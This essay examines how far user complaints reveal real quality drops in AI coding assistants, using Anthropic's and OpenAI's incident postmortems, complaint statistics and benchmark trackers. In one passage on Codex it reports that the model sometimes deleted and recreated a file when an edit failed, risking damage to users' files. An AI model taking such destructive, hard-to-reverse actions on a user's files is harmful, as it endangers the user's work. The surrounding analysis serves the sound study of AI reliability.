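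On 5 August, a routing fault began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two other faults appeared in late August and disrupted the model's choice of the next word. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer.

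About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. If 0.8% of requests had been misrouted at random, they would have been scattered among all users' normal answers. Instead, some people had several misrouted messages in a row and most had none, so the people affected had a better chance of noticing.

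Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic announced fixes for two faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began, and closed the incident on 17 September.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples. The small share of affected requests probably made the decline harder to detect too. If a test in early August had sent 1,000 requests along the same route as customers' requests, only about eight would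 have reached the wrong servers.

Some users accused Anthropic of making its models worse on purpose to save money. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that the company denied this and mentions an earlier fault that had affected two other models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, for 56.5 hours. If the denial is true, these users noticed a real drop in quality but were wrong about its cause.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

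The second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, came out on 23 April 2026. This time the models and the servers were working normally. The trouble came from three changes to Claude Code, the program through which developers let a model read and edit their files:

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers of slightly lower quality in internal tests |
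| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test |

Claude Code's effort setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. On the high setting, the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent.

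The bug affected people who left a session for more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, because processing it again would be slow and expensive. Instead, the program deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. They also reported reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic thinks the same bug caused.

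The instruction to write less set a limit of 100 words for Claude's final responses, unless the task needed more, and 25 words between actions. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. The company found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but again had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Two unrelated internal experiments had made the session bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find its cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites coverage in *Fortune*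 that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early replies, which implied that nothing was wrong.

Complaints about the effort setting are weaker evidence that users noticed a change themselves than complaints about the session bug, because Anthropic had told users about the new default. Anyone who had read the message could look for the effects of an announced change, as Wang and Yin's participants did. Users had not been told about the session bug, which made Claude lose its reasoning, and the symptoms they described closely match that fault.

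None of the three changes was in force from 10 to 16 April, at least for people who had installed the corrected version. A daily count of complaints over those days would show how many people still reported a decline after the first two causes were gone, but nobody seems to have made one.

InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching first to editing first, and that it reasoned less deeply than before. Such logs don't depend on anyone's memory of how good the assistant used to be, but they can still be misleading if the work changed over the same weeks, because a simple edit needs less research than a hard one.

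InfoQ also repeats a claim from Reddit that is much weaker evidence. One user said the instruction to write less was still present after Anthropic had announced its removal, and wrote a script to counteract it. InfoQ takes the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user expected the script to help and had no comparison without it.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

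Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's usage figures showed nothing unusual, but the company assigned a group of engineers to work full-time for a week on proposing and testing possible causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written by the Codex product lead, reports that the team found several small problems but no single large one that would explain a steady decline.

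Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI stopped using it. In less than 0.25% of sessions, a bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. When the model could not apply an edit, it sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which could cause damage if something interrupted it between the two steps.

Codex summarises a conversation when it nearly fills the amount of text the model can handle, then starts afresh from the summary. OpenAI confirmed in tests that performance falls as these summaries accumulate within a session, and a growing share of sessions were using them. Users were also connecting more external tools, and based on its tests, OpenAI recommends simple setups.

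Some people may have noticed a real decline in their results but wrongly attributed it to the model. Accuracy can also fall because a user asks for harder things or has longer conversations. A user who says "Codex has got worse" could mean that their results are worse or that the product is, so a researcher would need to ask about each separately.

Many users said that tasks were taking much longer, but OpenAI's records showed that response times had improved overall. The team found a few sessions in which the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so those users may have waited longer even though the servers were faster.

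A company's tests can miss real faults in its own product, as Anthropic's did twice. OpenAI's search was broader than a routine test. Its engineers tested every version of the program since 0.40 and each type of hardware, reviewed more than 100 changes to the software that passes requests to the model, and compared what the model received across several months. The only difference they found in what it received was two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance. The search makes a large fault unlikely, but it could have missed small ones like those the engineers did find.

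### Complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, drew praise at its release in September 2026 and complaints within days. At least some of these complaints had a real cause. On 12 September, Tibo, OpenAI's Codex product lead, announced that the team had worked with some of the users concerned and had found and fixed several defects (财闻, *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置*, 2026).

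Three days later, a Chinese technology news item, 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), reported that many forum users thought GPT-6 Astra had become stupid. Users writing in Chinese seemed to have the most complaints, and many believed that OpenAI was secretly passing their requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and Codex that day, and some users said it reduced the problem but didn't end it.

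The item's only evidence for the weaker model is forum posts, but it points readers to a web page for testing their own access. The page supplies three random challenges, and the user puts them to the model and pastes the answers back. Models asked for random numbers tend to produce them in a characteristic style, so the answers can indicate which model wrote them.

At best, this test identifies the model. It would miss a defect in the program around the model, like the one that deleted Claude's reasoning, because the right model would still be in place. A useful test would also need a known false alarm rate, meaning how often it indicates that OpenAI has substituted another model when people are using Astra. 快科技 does not give one.

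### How a crowd can detect what one user cannot

In a hypothetical example, a fault raises a coding assistant's failure rate from 20% to 24% of tasks. A developer who gives it 25 tasks a week would expect five failures a week before the fault and six after. The weekly count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about two. Even without a fault, about 38% of weeks would have six or more failures, so one such week is very little evidence of a fault.

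If 10,000 developers do the same, the expected number of failures rises from 50,000 to 60,000 a week, with a standard deviation of only about 200 from chance. Anyone who could count failures across all the developers would detect the increase within hours.

Companies can't count failures directly because they don't know which answers were wrong. They see only the few that users report. If users report one failure in 500, weekly reports rise from 100 to 120, with a standard deviation of about ten. That rise is suggestive but could still be chance. After four weeks, the company would have about 480 reports instead of 400, a difference of four standard deviations. This kind of delay fits Anthropic's experience, in which early complaints looked like normal variation.

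Having many users also helps reveal faults that are rare but unmistakable. Codex switched languages in at most 0.25% of sessions. At that rate, someone who used it 100 times would have had about a 22% chance of seeing the error at least once, and might have dismissed it as a fluke. Over 100,000 sessions, up to 250 would contain the error, and only one of those users would need to report it. OpenAI had improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made its fixes possible.

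This arithmetic assumes that people report independently, which they don't on a forum. Someone who has had an ordinary bad day with Claude reads that it has got worse, takes the bad day as evidence and adds a post. A thousand such posts may contain little more information than the first few.

### What a wave of complaints is worth

Users also complain about systems that haven't changed. In 2023, many said that GPT-4 had declined. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Vice President Denies They're Making ChatGPT Stupider* that Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, replied that people notice more problems when they use a model more heavily. OpenAI had an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. Chen and colleagues found that standards rose among people who judged unchanged chatbots, and participants in the face recognition experiment often reported changes that had not happened.

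An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a product has a fault in 10% of weeks. Complaints surge in 95% of the weeks with a fault, and in 50% of the weeks without one. Over 200 weeks, that gives:

| | Wave of complaints | No wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No fault | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Of the 109 weeks with a wave, 19 have a fault, so the chance of a fault is about 17% in those weeks, compared with 10% overall. A quiet week is more informative, because the chance falls to about 1%.

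The crowd in this example is quite good at detecting faults, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 50%, which give a d′ of about 1.6. Its complaints are still weak evidence of a fault, because faults are uncommon and the crowd often complains when there is none. If complaints surged in only 10% of normal weeks, a surge would raise the chance of a fault to about 51%.

A starting chance of 10% may be too low for some products. The problems in Anthropic's two postmortems were active for about ten of the 37 weeks between 5 August 2025 and 20 April 2026. That share overstates how common such problems are, because the period begins and ends with one. If the starting chance were 30%, a wave of complaints would raise it to about 45%, so it would still be unclear whether quality had dropped.

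Complaints that come soon after a release can be even weaker evidence of a quality drop. 快科技 remarks that complaints of this kind appear within days of every new model. If they appear whether or not anything is wrong, a wave of them in the first week is no evidence that quality has dropped.

The content of complaints can be much better evidence of a fault than their number. Suppose that someone posts an example that others can reproduce in 60% of the waves caused by a fault, but in only 2% of the rest. Applied to the table, those rates give about 11 weeks with a fault and two without, so the chance of a fault in a wave with such an example would be about 86%. The 60% and 2% are again invented, but specific examples did help both companies find their faults.

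### Independent benchmarks

Some developers have tried to settle these arguments by testing the products every day. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a tracker that Brown started because people in the online disputes never posted numbers. It records the share of real programming problems from the SWE-Bench-Pro set that each assistant solves unaided.

Another tracker, by Marginlab, gives Claude Code 50 of these problems a day. With 50 problems, a change in the pass rate has to reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 problems) and 2.3 points over four weeks (1,400 problems).

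Anthropic's instruction to write less was in force for only four days, in which such a tracker would have run about 200 problems. Its detection threshold would have been six or seven points, so it would probably have missed a drop of 3%. It would also have missed the session bug, which affected only sessions that someone had left for more than an hour, because automatic tests don't normally pause for that long. A flat benchmark score therefore doesn't show that users are wrong when they say the product has got worse for them.

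Trackers can also raise false alarms. Brown's charts show a 90% confidence interval for each day. Even if nothing changed for 95 days, the true pass rate would fall outside the interval on nine or ten of them, and someone looking for a decline could pick out the days with low scores.

Pooling a month of results is safer. In early 2026, qwesr123, a member of the forum Hacker News, pointed out in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that Marginlab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. This is evidence that performance on the benchmark problems had fallen, though a pass rate alone can't show why. The drop came before the changes of March and April, so it doesn't confirm them.

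### What users did

Neither company's account of these incidents includes how many customers cancelled, or whether users accepted fewer of the assistant's code changes while it performed badly. The complaints show that some people noticed, but there is almost no public evidence on whether anyone relied on the assistants less.

The effort setting provides the clearest record of users' behaviour. After users complained, Anthropic added startup notices and a selector that made the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. The complaints may have come from a minority who switched back to high, while the majority were content with faster answers or never thought about the setting. Some users may also have disliked the results but left the setting alone. Anthropic does not report which settings the users who complained had chosen, so it is unclear from its figures how far each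 explanation applies. The setting also doesn't measure reliance, since someone can leave it on medium and check every line Claude writes.

Tibo reports that more people were using Codex, and using it more often, while the complaints came in. As with national surveys, new users can hide the departure of old ones. The engineers also trained statistical models to predict hourly user retention (whether people kept using the product) from details such as the hardware, the program version and the time of day. These models gave some support to the finding that the older hardware was worse.

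This is weak evidence that people responded to a difference in quality that they could hardly have identified. Users could not see which hardware was processing their requests, but they may have known that the answers were poor and stopped for that reason. Like Ruth, who overrules recommendations that don't fit the claim, they would not need to know that anything had changed.

Some users don't monitor an assistant's work, so they aren't in a position to notice when its quality drops. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a drop is obvious to someone working alongside the assistant, but can stay hidden in an automated process until three tasks later. A company that runs Claude Code overnight without review accepts everything it produces, and continues to do so after a fault.

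Anthropic's routing fault created something close to an experiment, because some Claude Code users had messages misrouted and others did not. The share of each group that complained of a drop in quality would give a hit rate and a false alarm rate for real users. Anthropic would have to compare people who sent similar numbers of messages and leave out those affected by the other two faults. Message volume matters because heavy users were more likely both to have a message misrouted and to complain about something. Anthropic could then use records of how often people in each group kept or undid Claude's edits to check whether those who complained had relied on it less, and whether some of those who did not complain had too.
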